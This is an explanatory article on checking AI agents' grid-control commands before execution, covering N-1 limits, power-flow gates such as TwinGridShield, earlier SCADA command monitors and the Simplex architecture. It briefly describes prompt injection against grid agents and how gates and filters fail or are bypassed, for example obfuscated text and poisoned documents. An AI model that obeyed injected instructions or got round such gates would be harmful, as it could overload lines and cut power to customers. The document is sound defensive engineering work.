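# Formal Verification of AI Agents' Control Commands on Power Grids and Other Critical Infrastructure

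## What commands can an AI agent send to a power grid, and what limits must they respect?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets a stated property in every case the proof's assumptions cover. Engineers who apply it to AI in power grids, water works and factories want to know, before a machine carries out a control command, whether that command would push the physical process past one of its limits. Control commands change the process, while queries only read from it. The computers and devices that monitor and operate such processes are called operational technology, or OT.

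Research on verifying AI agents' control commands is furthest along for power grids. A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so power plants have to produce, second by second, what customers consume plus what the lines lose as heat. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local delivery. Circuit breakers at the ends of each line connect or disconnect it. Much of the difficulty of checking a command comes from how power flows. It divides among all the available paths according to the laws of circuits, so operators cannot choose which line it takes. When one line is disconnected, its share moves to the others at once.

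This section uses the example of three identical lines running side by side between two substations. Each can carry 100 megawatts (MW), and they currently carry 180 MW in total, or 60 MW each. An AI agent proposes to open one line, line B, so that a crew can repair it.

### From the control room to the breaker

The command starts in the energy management system (EMS), the computer tools operators use to monitor and control the grid. NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, lists supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) among these tools in its *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021). SCADA software gathers measurements from remote sites and sends commands back to them. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the rest of the route in its 2023 guide to OT security. A control server at the control centre sends the message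 by radio, cable or satellite to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a small computer at the field site that operates the equipment. For line B, an RTU in each substation operates the breaker at that end of the line. The control server receives the result when it next polls the site; NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as typical polling intervals. A command to a generator also passes through the power station's own control system, which adjusts the machines until their output matches the new target.

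Engineers often describe this route with the Purdue model, a layered map of industrial networks. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sets out the levels as follows:

- Level 0 holds the field devices, such as sensors and breakers.
- Level 1 holds local controllers, including RTUs.
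- Level 2 holds local supervision: SCADA and the operators' screens.
- Level 3 holds site-wide supervision. The guidance does not list the EMS, but its wide view of the grid fits best here.
- Levels 4 and 5 hold the business networks.

According to the agencies, predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (LLMs) run at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the plant. An LLM's command to open line B would therefore have to pass from the top levels to the bottom, and engineers can put a check at each boundary it crosses.

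The control room needs to know the grid's current state before anyone can judge a command, but some measurements are missing, some are noisy and a few contradict each other. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a line that appears to carry 58 MW although the breakers connecting it show as open, so either the breaker status is out of date or the flow reading is wrong. A program called the state estimator resolves such conflicts as well as it can. It takes the measurements z and a model h of what each instrument should read if the grid were in condition x, and looks for the x that minimizes the weighted sum of squared mismatches, Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ(x))². The resulting state estimate gives a voltage magnitude and angle for every node. Transmission control rooms typically compute one within 60 seconds, and Choi and colleagues put the success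 rate at around 99.9%.

All later calculations start from the state estimate, including the power flow calculation (which works out how power spreads through the network) and the analysis of possible failures. North American companies reported 220 energy management system (EMS) failures to NERC from 2018 to 2020, and 103 of them were losses of the state estimator or of the failure analysis that depends on it. None led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. But an automatic check that needed a fresh estimate would not have had one while the estimator was down, and the median EMS outage lasted about an hour.

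### The commands and how fast they act

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, lists what operators may do to keep a grid within limits. The table shows the main items with approximate time scales, and adds two automatic functions for comparison.

| Command | What it changes | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Protection trip | Disconnects a line or machine with a fault | Milliseconds |
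| Automatic generation control | Adjusts several power plants to correct frequency | Every few seconds |
| Switching | Opens or closes lines and other connections | Under a second for the breaker, minutes to prepare |
| Voltage setpoints, transformer taps, capacitors | Raises or lowers voltage | Seconds to minutes |
| Redispatch | Moves production from one plant to another | Minutes |
| Curtailment | Holds a wind or solar farm below its possible output | Minutes |
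| Load shedding | Cuts off some customers to save the rest | Seconds if automatic, minutes if manual |

Protection is handled by relays, devices beside the equipment that detect a fault and trip the breaker without a command from the control room. No current proposal requires an LLM to match their speed, and a check that takes a second would be too slow for protection. Redispatch allows far more time. After a sudden loss of generation in Continental Europe, the first automatic reserves must be fully active within 30 seconds, and operators then have 15 minutes to bring the frequency back to normal. A check that takes several seconds fits easily within those 15 minutes.

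Relays protect equipment by disconnecting badly overloaded lines, even when the rest of the grid needs them. A careless command can therefore set off further disconnections that nobody ordered.

### The limits

A process constraint is a physical or operating limit that the process must stay within. The states that meet every constraint written into a check make up its safe set. For a grid the main constraints are these:

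- Line flow: |F| ≤ Fmax for every line, where Fmax is the most the line can carry without overheating. Operators may also define a higher limit that holds for a short time only.
- Voltage: Vmin ≤ V ≤ Vmax at every node. For the 300–400 kilovolt grid in Continental Europe the band is 0.90 to 1.05 times the reference voltage, which on a 400 kilovolt base means 360 to 420 kilovolts.
- Generator output: Pmin ≤ P ≤ Pmax, with a further limit on how fast P may change.
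- Power balance: total generation = total consumption + losses. This is an equation, and any mismatch appears as a change in frequency.
- Frequency: |f − 50 Hz| ≤ 0.05 Hz in Continental Europe as the standard range.
- Connectivity: every customer keeps a path of closed lines to a source of power. In a grid meant to run as one piece, the number of separate islands must equal 1.

Some of these limits can be exceeded for a limited time. The European Commission allows the frequency to be outside the standard range for up to 15,000 minutes a year, nearly 3% of the time, and separately limits momentary deviations to 0.8 Hz. Whoever writes a verification check has to decide which of these limits a command must never breach.

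When a command looks harmless but isn't, the reason is most often that it breaks the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. This means that |F after the loss of c| ≤ Fmax must hold for every line and every possible loss c, and voltage must also stay within its limits. Under EU law, each grid operator draws up a contingency list of the losses to consider. The list can include several simultaneous failures with a common cause when, for instance, bad weather makes them more likely. Operators must check the grid against this list at least every 15 minutes.

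The agent's command to disconnect line B passes a check of present flows but fails this rule. With all three lines in service, each carries 60 MW, and if one fails the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within the limit. After the command, the two remaining lines already carry 90 MW each, so the failure of either would leave the other with 180 MW, almost twice its limit. In the regulation's terms, the command has moved the grid from the normal state to the alert state, in which no limit is yet broken but a listed failure would break one, and the available countermeasures could not bring the grid back within it. An emergency state begins when a limit is broken.

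The same regulation exempts operators from the N-1 rule during switching sequences and while they prepare a countermeasure. It also exempts them where the consequences would stay local, unless a member state decides otherwise. A program that enforced the rule at all times would therefore block some switching sequences that the law permits.

Other infrastructure has limits of the same form. The water level in a tank must satisfy hmin ≤ h ≤ hmax, the pressure in a pipe must satisfy p ≤ pmax, and an interlock may prevent a pump from starting while its intake valve is shut. Chemical plants add what NIST calls a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary controls, so it still works if they fail. It plays a similar role to the relay on a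 power line. The main difference from the grid is speed, because a tank takes time to overflow, whereas the flow from line B reaches neighbouring lines at once.

### Who or what issues the command

Two quite different kinds of AI appear in this research. One is the learned controller, a neural network trained to choose control actions directly from measurements. It might, for example, take in forty voltages and output six setpoints. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), lists generation control, battery dispatch and network switching as tasks for which researchers have studied such controllers. Because the neural network is a fixed mathematical function, often a small one, a proof about its behaviour is at least conceivable.

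An LLM agent is a large language model that acts by calling software tools. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out grid studies, the model receives at each turn a description of the task, the permitted tools, the remaining budget and the results so far. It returns one structured command that names a tool and its arguments. In the running example, these are a tool for opening lines and the label B. An intermediate program rejects unknown tools and malformed arguments before it runs anything, but a command that passes this check can still overload a line. *TwinGridShield* (2026), which describes a system for authorising grid agents' commands, makes the same point about its own format check.

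An LLM's training doesn't guarantee that its outputs obey the laws of circuits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a number the model made up reads as fluently as one from a trusted solver. The paper proposes that the LLM plan and call tools, a conventional solver do the computation, and a separate step verify the result. In one of the paper's trials, an agent built this way had to clear limit violations after equipment failures. It cut the total number of violations by 52.3% and fully repaired 17 of 39 cases, leaving violations in the other 22.

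LLM agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike learned controllers, because they read text. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads as data, such as an outage report or an equipment label, and the model follows them as if its operator had written them. CISA and its partners list prompt injection as a cybersecurity risk specific to AI.

How much these limits matter depends on whether the AI advises operators or executes commands itself. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that helps staff with outage reports, where a person can still catch its mistakes. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for transmission control rooms, where certified operators make the switching decisions. In that design, any tool with side effects needs an approval token that works only once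 and only for the exact user, session, tool and arguments approved, so an approval to open line B cannot be used to open line C.

Some systems also execute commands without a person in the loop, though Stewart and colleagues find that the industry is still cautious about this. They cite a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to anticipate equipment failures and has reportedly prevented 536 outages by rerouting power automatically. In such designs, a gate (a program outside the agent that approves or rejects each command) replaces the operator's final check.

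### Four things that people call verification

Testing means trying a system on a set of cases and counting the successes, as benchmarks such as *PowerAgentBench-SS* do for LLM agents. A high score is evidence of how the agent will perform in similar cases, but it doesn't show what the agent will do in conditions unlike those tested.

Simulating a single case gives a more certain result, but only for one starting condition and one command. For example, an engineer enters 180 MW, opens line B in the model, removes another line and sees the overload.

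A run-time check runs such a simulation from the grid's live state when the agent proposes a command, and can block the command. *TwinGridShield*, for example, uses the current state x and the proposed action a to predict the next state, f(x, a), before the control interface receives anything. The check allows line B to open if the flow across the three lines is 80 MW, but blocks the command if the flow is 180 MW. It doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action, which makes it well suited to LLMs.

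A proof covers all cases. If the total flow is D, opening line B leaves two lines, and losing one more leaves a single line carrying all of D. The command therefore respects the N-1 rule for line flow whenever D ≤ 100 MW, including at values nobody has simulated. Proofs about real controllers are much longer, but they often similarly show that for every state x in the safe set and every command a that the controller or gate allows, f(x, a) is also in the safe set.

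People who call a grid agent "verified" may mean any of these, and some are much stronger than others. Even the proof about line B makes assumptions, which raise three questions that anyone doing a check must answer.

A proof that a command is safe depends on the model used to predict the command's effect. The argument above assumes that three identical lines are the only paths between the substations. If there is also a fourth, weaker line, it will carry part of the flow, which the proof does not cover.

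The proof covers line flow but not voltage, so a command that meets its constraints could still leave a town with voltage too low to run its motors.

The value of D comes from the state estimate. *TwinGridShield* lists this estimate, the network model and the set of limits among the components that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. If the agent and the gate use the same wrong value, their results will agree but both be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) reviewed earlier work on LLM agents for power systems and found no study that had tested this by corrupting the evidence the two share.

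## How is a single command checked against a model of the grid before it is carried out?

If the state estimate, the network model and the list of limits are all correct, the gate only has to predict the command's effect and compare it with the limits. Md Fazley Rafy's *TwinGridShield* is a good design to study because it gives the release rule as a formula and proves a short theorem about it. Checking commands this way is older than LLM agents. By 2013, security researchers were running power flow calculations on SCADA commands to catch attackers.

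### From proposal to release

The agent in this design has no credentials for the equipment, so it can only submit proposals to the gate, which accepts four kinds. A redispatch command names a generator and its new output. A switching command names a branch (a line or transformer) to open. A load-shedding command names a bus (a node where lines, generators or customers connect) and the fraction of its demand to cut. The fourth kind is a proposal to do nothing.

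Each proposal goes through these steps:

1. The gate checks the form of the command: whether the generator or branch exists, whether the number is in range, and whether any field is missing.
2. It takes a read-only snapshot of the grid's state, which includes the closed lines, the output of each generator and the demand at each bus.
3. It applies the command to the snapshot and solves a power flow, which gives the predicted next state.
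4. It tests that predicted state against the safe set.
5. If the state passes, the gate releases the command to the control interface. If it fails, the equipment receives nothing. The gate returns a list of the limits that the command would have broken, and hands the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

The gate also keeps a log that is hard to falsify. Each entry rₜ records the state, the command, the decision and the reason. The gate computes a short fingerprint hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ) from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The log helps investigators after an incident but does not affect the decision.

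### Predicting where the power will go

Step 3 needs a power flow calculation, which engineers do in one of two ways. AC power flow is nonlinear and includes voltage. *TwinGridShield* uses DC power flow, a linear approximation that leaves out voltage. DC power flow also describes alternating-current grids; its name comes from the resemblance between its equations and those of a direct-current circuit.

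In the DC version, the flow on the line from bus i to bus j is

Fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where θ is the voltage angle at a bus (how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of a reference) and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. At each bus, the flows out minus the flows in must equal production minus consumption. For a whole network, *TwinGridShield* writes this as

p = AᵀBAθ and f = BAθ

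Here p lists the net production at every bus and f the flow on every branch. A is a table of which buses each branch connects, and B holds the values 1/x. Given p, the gate solves the first equation for θ and puts θ into the second to get the flows. One generator, called the slack generator, makes up any difference between total production and total demand.

A grid with three buses is small enough to solve by hand. Three lines of equal reactance join the buses in a triangle. Generators at buses 1 and 2 produce 45 MW each, and customers at bus 3 consume 90 MW. Lines 1–3 and 2–3 can carry 100 MW each, and line 1–2 can carry 50 MW. If θ₃ = 0 and the units make each reactance equal to 1, the balance at the two generator buses is

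2θ₁ − θ₂ = P₁ and 2θ₂ − θ₁ = P₂

which gives the flows

F₁₃ = (2P₁ + P₂)/3, F₂₃ = (P₁ + 2P₂)/3, F₁₂ = (P₁ − P₂)/3

Power from generator 1 can reach the customers directly or through bus 2. The route through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries one third of the generator's output and the direct line carries two thirds.

An agent now considers two commands. One shifts production to 80 MW from generator 1 and 10 MW from generator 2, perhaps because generator 1 is cheaper. The other opens line 1–3 for maintenance. The table shows the predicted flows in MW.

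| Command | Line 1–3 (limit 100) | Line 2–3 (limit 100) | Line 1–2 (limit 50) | Flows right after the command | After the loss of one more line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 45 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| Shift to 80 and 10 MW | 56.7 | 33.3 | 23.3 | Pass | Fail |
| Open line 1–3 | Open | 90 | 45 | Pass | Fail |
| Both | Open | 90 | 80 | Fail | Fail |

The shift breaks the N-1 rule, even though it leaves every line below 60% of its limit. If line 1–3 then fails, all 80 MW from generator 1 has to go through line 1–2, which can carry only 50 MW. A gate that tests only the flows right after the command would approve the shift. *TwinGridShield* is such a gate. Its limits cover connectivity, branch flows, generator output and load shedding, and Rafy leaves the analysis of further failures to future work. To enforce N-1, a gate has to repeat the prediction with each listed element removed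 and require every result to be in the safe set.

Opening line 1–3 with both generators at 45 MW puts 90 MW on line 2–3 and 45 MW on line 1–2, both within their limits. But it fails the N-1 test, because losing line 2–3 would then leave bus 3 without power. A gate that always enforced N-1 would therefore always prevent a crew from working on either line into bus 3 while customers there needed power.

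Carrying out both commands puts 80 MW on line 1–2 at once, so the pair fails even the simpler test. The gate catches this only if its snapshot is up to date. If the agent sends the two commands within a second and the gate checks both against the same snapshot, each passes on its own, and line 1–2 ends up 60% over its limit. The gate therefore has to add every command it releases to the snapshot before it checks the next one.

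### The guarantee and its three assumptions

*TwinGridShield* defines the safe set S as all states x that meet four conditions:

- The network is connected and the power flow has a solution.
- |fₖ(x)| ≤ f̄ₖ for every branch k, where f̄ₖ is its rating.
- Every generator's output lies between its minimum and maximum.
- The amount of load shed, both in total and at critical customers, stays within a set budget.

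Write f̂(x, a) for the state that the model predicts after command a in state x. The release rule is then

G(x, a) = 1 if a has a valid form and f̂(x, a) ∈ S, and G(x, a) = 0 otherwise

and the gate releases a command only if G = 1.

The theorem states that no released command takes the grid outside S, given three assumptions. First, every request to the equipment passes through the gate. Second, the equipment carries out only commands the gate releases. Third, f̂ exactly predicts every quantity that S depends on.

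The proof takes a few lines. If the gate releases a command, then G(x, a) = 1, so the predicted next state lies in S. By the third assumption the real values of those quantities equal the predicted ones, so the real next state lies in S too. By the first two assumptions, no other command reaches the equipment. ∎

The theorem does little more than restate the release rule, and most of the practical work is making its assumptions true. The first two assumptions concern wiring, passwords and software permissions. If an engineer plugs a laptop into an RTU and opens a breaker from there, the command bypasses the gate and the theorem no longer applies.

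The third assumption requires the model to predict flows exactly, which DC power flow cannot do on a real grid because it leaves out the energy lost as heat. If the gate keeps a margin, it is enough to assume that the true flow on each line never differs from the predicted flow by more than ε. The gate then requires |F| ≤ Fmax − ε for the predicted flow, so the true flow cannot exceed Fmax. This margin makes the gate reject some useful commands. With ε = 10 MW, it would reject the command to open line 1–3 in the example, because line 1–2 would carry 45 MW against a reduced limit of 40 MW. Somebody also has to establish ε. Rafy recommends margins for field use but doesn't derive a value for them.

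The theorem also covers only the state right after one command, so it leaves open whether any safe command remains from there.

### A trial in which the gate could hardly fail

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus grid, a small standard test network with five generators and 20 branches. The standard version has no branch ratings tight enough to matter, so Rafy gave each branch a rating of 135% of its normal flow, or 25 MW where that was higher. Rafy ran 1,000 trials, each with slightly different demand. A program, rather than an LLM, picked the commands at random. In half the trials, it imitated an agent under prompt injection by choosing an unsafe command with a probability of 84%.

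Without a gate, 421 of the 500 commands in the attacked trials were unsafe and went through. A format check stopped none of them because all were well formed. A text filter for prompt injection let 210 through; it caught blatant instructions and role-play but missed obfuscated text and poisoned documents. The gate let no unsafe commands through and blocked no safe ones. Over all 1,000 trials, it refused 461 commands, of which 330 would have overloaded a branch, 66 would have split the grid and 65 would have shed too much load. The median check took 0.18 milliseconds.

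The 421 measures nothing about LLMs, since Rafy set the probability in advance. To count unsafe releases, Rafy used a second program that labeled each command as safe or unsafe, using the same DC model, state, ratings and limits as the gate. The program labeled a command unsafe if the model predicted a state outside S, and the gate refused commands on the same condition. Any count of unsafe releases other than zero would therefore have meant a bug in the code.

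The trial shows that the code follows its rule, and Rafy interprets it the same way. It cannot show that the grid is safe, because any error in the model would have affected both the labels and the gate. The 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76% likewise applies to how often the code departs from its rule, not how often it would damage a real grid. In a separate trial with deliberately wrong loads and ratings, the gate did release unsafe commands.

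*Agreement Is Not Assurance* contains a more informative test because it keeps the two models separate. One model stands in for the real grid and determines whether a command was unsafe. The gate has no access to that model and relies on a second model and noisy measurements. The commands raised the output of solar plants on a 123-bus distribution network, and all of them would have brought the highest voltage close to its limit of 1.05 times the nominal value. With no attack and no errors in the network records, a gate using AC power flow approved 3% of the unsafe commands and refused 3% of the safe ones. A few mistakes were unavoidable, because the gate's prediction of the highest voltage was typically off by about 0.0008 and some unsafe commands would have pushed the voltage only 0.0005 over the limit. None of the wrongly approved commands would have pushed it more than 0.5% over.

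### Earlier checks on SCADA commands

An attacker who gets into a control network can send correctly formatted commands, which security software that looks for malformed or unusual traffic will not detect. *Semantic Security Analysis of SCADA Networks to Detect Malicious Control Commands* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2013) proposes checking what a command would do to the grid. A monitor reads the traffic between the control centre and the substations and ignores requests that only read data. When it sees a command that would change something, it calculates the power flow that would result. In a simulated day with about 80,000 messages, only about 2,700 needed this calculation, which took about 70 milliseconds for a 9-bus grid and 170 milliseconds for a 300-bus grid.

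Control rooms already run N-1 analysis, which calculates what would happen if any single element failed, but this doesn't cover an attacker who opens three lines at once. One message in DNP3, a common protocol for grid equipment, can operate four breakers. Operators can't prepare for every combination. The 30-bus test grid has 41 lines, which makes 10,660 possible sets of three, and a national grid with over 3,000 lines has billions. The monitor only needs to check the lines that the command would open, which takes one calculation.

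In *Runtime Semantic Security Analysis to Detect and Mitigate Control-Related Attacks* (Lin, Slagell and colleagues, 2016), the same group tested a faster version on a model of the Polish grid with 2,736 buses. Opening three lines that already carried more than 70% of their limit overloaded at least one other line in over 90% of attempts. Their monitor lets the breakers open while it calculates the effect. If it finds an overload, the relays close the breakers again, using a function they already have for lightning strikes. This leaves 667 milliseconds for the calculation, during which the attacker's command stays in effect.

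El Hariri, Faddel and Mohammed, in *An Artificially Intelligent Physical Model-Checking Approach to Detect Switching-Related Attacks*, avoided solving a power flow during operation. They solved it in advance for 37 cases on the 14-bus grid (the normal state and 36 single disconnections) and trained a neural network to reproduce the results. A set of rules then passes the command, passes it with an alert to the operator, or discards it. Operators need to override refusals for maintenance, and can do so through a separate encrypted channel. Despite the paper's title, the method is not model checking in the usual computer science sense, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. The neural network's only input is a code for the element to be switched, so its output does not change with demand unless someone retrains it.

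In a similar approach for other industrial plants, *A Multidimensional Critical State Analysis for Detecting Intrusions in SCADA Systems* bases intrusion detection on whether the plant is in a critical state. The US Department of Energy's *Cyber-Physical Modeling and Simulation for Situational Awareness* (2014) describes a Georgia Tech project to check control messages against models of the grid. The project had three utilities as partners and planned demonstrations at utility sites.

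The closest forerunner of today's gates was a response to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which an intruder used a control centre computer to open many breakers. In *Securing Substations through Command Authentication Using On-the-fly Simulation of Power System Dynamics*, Mashima, Chen and colleagues put a gateway in each substation. The gateway holds each incoming command and reports it to a central checker, which simulates the consequences. The gateway then releases or cancels the command. Because the attacker may control the SCADA server, the checker gathers its own measurements by listening to network traffic.

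Mashima and colleagues also found a weakness in all the checks described so far, which calculate only the steady state the grid eventually settles into. On a 37-bus, 60 Hz test grid, they disconnected one generator. In the new steady state, no line carried more than 81% of its limit and every voltage was normal, so a power flow check would have passed the command. But a simulation of the seconds after the disconnection showed the frequency falling to 58.62 Hz and staying below 59 Hz for over seven seconds, which clearly violated the standard they used. *Impact of Malicious SCADA Commands on Power Grids Dynamic Responses* makes the same criticism of its authors' earlier method, and adds that generators can fall out of step with each other during such swings.

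Mashima and colleagues' release rule also differs from *TwinGridShield*'s when the grid is already outside the safe set. *TwinGridShield* blocks every command that doesn't bring the grid all the way back in one step. Suppose the three-bus grid has line 1–3 open and 80 MW on line 1–2. Reducing generator 1 to 60 MW and raising generator 2 to 30 MW would cut the flow on line 1–2 to 60 MW, but that is still over the 50 MW limit, so the gate would block the command. Mashima and colleagues instead simulate the grid with and without the command, and block it only if it makes things worse. In one of their tests, operators respond to the loss of a generator by shedding five loads in turn. The fourth prevents the grid from breaking up, but the first three only delay the break-up from 6.0 seconds to 8.6, so *TwinGridShield*'s rule would have blocked them.

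When commands arrive close together, the checker simulates every possible combination of decisions on the earlier ones in parallel. If two commands are still waiting for a decision, there are four combinations of approvals and refusals, and the checker tests a third command against each. The number of combinations doubles with every waiting command, which is tolerable only because operators rarely send many at once.

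Holding a command until it has been checked can take too long. A full check of the 37-bus grid needed about 1.0 second, but after the loss of a generator, some recovery commands could wait only 0.9 seconds before a limit was broken. The researchers therefore let some commands, chosen at random or by type, go through without delay. This may be sensible for the grid, but it means the first assumption of Rafy's theorem no longer holds.

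### What a stricter check costs

A DC check takes so little time that it is natural to ask for more. One obvious improvement is to use AC power flow, which can also test voltage limits. For each bus i it has two equations:

Pᵢ = Σₖ VᵢVₖ (Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ))

Qᵢ = Σₖ VᵢVₖ (Gᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ) − Bᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ))

P is the net real power produced at the bus, which does useful work. Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing net work but helps maintain the voltage V. G and B describe the lines, and G accounts for the losses. The DC version makes three simplifications: every V equals 1, every G equals 0, and the angle differences are small enough that the sine of each is about equal to the angle itself. The first equation then becomes Pᵢ = Σₖ Bᵢₖ(θᵢ − θₖ), and the DC version omits the second.

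These simplifications can cause large errors. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which DC flows were wrong by as much as 35%. In their own tests on the 30-bus grid, the DC version had a false-negative rate of 20%, where a false negative is a case in which it found no overload but the AC version found at least one. A gate that relied on the DC version would approve an unsafe command in each such case.

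AC equations can't be solved directly, so a solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step. On the Polish grid this took about 600 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues cut that to under 200 milliseconds, with almost no loss of accuracy, by starting from the last known state and limiting the number of steps. Sometimes the solver doesn't converge, and a cautious gate then rejects the command, even though a solution may exist.

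A closely related problem, called AC feasibility, is much harder. It is the problem of determining whether any generator settings can meet demand within the limits. Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014), in *AC-Feasibility on Tree Networks is NP-Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard even on networks without loops. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

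The proof uses a star-shaped network in which many generators each have their own line to a single customer, who needs fixed amounts of real and reactive power. The ratio of real to reactive power on each line depends on the angle difference. A line delivers the ratio the customer needs only when it is idle or at its maximum angle. At any angle in between, the ratio is off in the same direction on every line, so the errors can't cancel out. Every generator must therefore be fully on or fully off, and the problem becomes whether some of the given numbers add up exactly to a target. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

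Bienstock and Verma (2015), in *Strong NP-hardness of AC power flows feasibility*, proved the stronger result that, for networks with loops, the problem stays hard even if all the numbers have few digits. They designed a small network that can carry either less than 0.16 units of power or between 0.77 and 0.89. It works like a switch with two positions, and by connecting many copies they could encode a logic puzzle known to be hard.

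Neither result rules out checking a command with AC power flow, because the difficulty lies in searching through all possible generator settings, and a command such as "80 MW and 10 MW" fixes them. A gate still has to search if it does more than accept or reject commands. A shield that replaces a bad command has to find a safe one, and a gate that allows an overload after a failure, provided that operators could correct it, has to establish that a correction exists.

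The N-1 rule adds computing time, since a grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single failures to check. If the gate also has to cover any two failures at once, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to check. The table multiplies these numbers by the times that Lin and colleagues measured on the Polish grid with a desktop computer. The last row uses Mashima and colleagues' estimate of about 10 seconds to simulate the swings of a 2,000-bus grid.

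| Calculation | One case | 1,000 single failures | 499,500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | 6–60 milliseconds | 6–60 seconds | 50 minutes to 8 hours |
| AC power flow, faster version | 0.2 seconds | 3 minutes | 28 hours |
| AC power flow, full | 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes | 83 hours |
| Simulation of the swings | 10 seconds | 3 hours | 58 days |

Newer processors shorten all of these times, and so does using more of them, because each case can run independently. With a thousand such computers, the full AC check of all pairs would take about five minutes, which is acceptable for planned maintenance but too slow for many emergencies.

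Control rooms usually save time by ranking the possible failures with a quick DC calculation and running AC power flow only on the worst. An AI gate could do the same, but its guarantee would cover only the failures it had checked with AC power flow. A failure that causes low voltage but no overload could rank near the bottom of the DC list, because the DC calculation fixes every voltage at its normal value.

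## How can a check cover sequences of commands and the moments after each one?

Every command in a series can pass its own check, and the series can still lead the grid to a point where no good command is left. In the three-bus grid of the previous section, suppose an agent opens line 1–3 for repair while customers at bus 3 consume 90 MW. All of that power now arrives over line 2–3, which can carry 100 MW, so the command passes a gate that tests only the flows right after it. Two hours later, demand at bus 3 rises to 110 MW. Shifting production between the generators doesn't help, because line 2–3 is the only way into bus 3, and line 1–3 can't return to service while a crew is working on it. The operator has to disconnect 10 MW of demand. With line 1–3 in service, the two lines into bus 3 would have carried 55 MW each.

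### Safe states and recoverable states

The state right after line 1–3 opened was in the safe set, because it met every limit. It may not have been in the recoverable set, which contains only the safe states from which some sequence of allowed commands keeps the process safe from then on. In symbols, the recoverable set R is the largest subset of the safe set S with this property:

for every x in R there is an allowed command a such that f(x, a, w) ∈ R for every w in W

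Here W contains the disturbances the designer considers, such as changes in demand. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, calls any set with this property control invariant.

Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on W and on the list of allowed commands. If demand can reach 110 MW before the repair ends, and the rules forbid load shedding, the state with line 1–3 open is safe but not recoverable. If demand can't exceed 95 MW, or if the rules allow 10 MW of load shedding, the same state is recoverable.

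A gate can use the recoverable set by replacing S with R in its release rule. Every command it releases then leads to a state in R, and from any state in R there is another command that keeps the state in R. By induction, the process never breaks a limit and the gate always has a command it can approve. *TwinGridShield*'s theorem does not guarantee this.

R is hard to compute. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backward from the states that break a limit. It adds every state from which a violation has become unavoidable, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the largest recoverable set. As Schoellig and colleagues note, this calculation uses a lattice of points covering all possible states, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten values for each of six variables make a million points. A model of a 140-bus grid can have 700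 variables, which would make 10⁷⁰⁰ points. Engineers therefore use methods that need only part of the recoverable set, or that never compute it explicitly.

### Simplex: stay where a simple controller can take over

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that can't be verified with a simple, verified one. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), which Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

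The simple controller is the fallback. Engineers prove that, from any state in a certain region, it keeps the process within its limits indefinitely. This region is usually smaller than the full recoverable set because it depends on what one particular controller can do. A decision module lets the advanced controller run the process as long as its next command keeps the state inside the region. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that the region has to allow for the physical system's inertia so that the fallback controller has time to act.

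*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. An unverified program sorts a list quickly, and a short verified program checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. With a physical process, it is often impossible to tell whether a command is right, but it is enough to know that the simple controller could cope with its result. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

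Sha lists three properties that someone has to verify:

- Faults in the advanced controller can't corrupt the fallback controller or the switching software.
- The fallback controller always runs on time.
- The fallback controller works correctly under every fault the design considers.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that both the fallback controller and the decision module must run in every control cycle. If an operating system crash stops either one, the guarantee no longer holds.

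When the advanced controller is a neural network, the decision module still needs a test for each command. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three such tests. The first shrinks the region by the furthest the state can move in one step, and the module switches controllers as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. The second simulates the command for one step, which is enough only if the model has no randomness. The third computes all the states the process could reach within one step, and the module switches if any of them lies outside the region.

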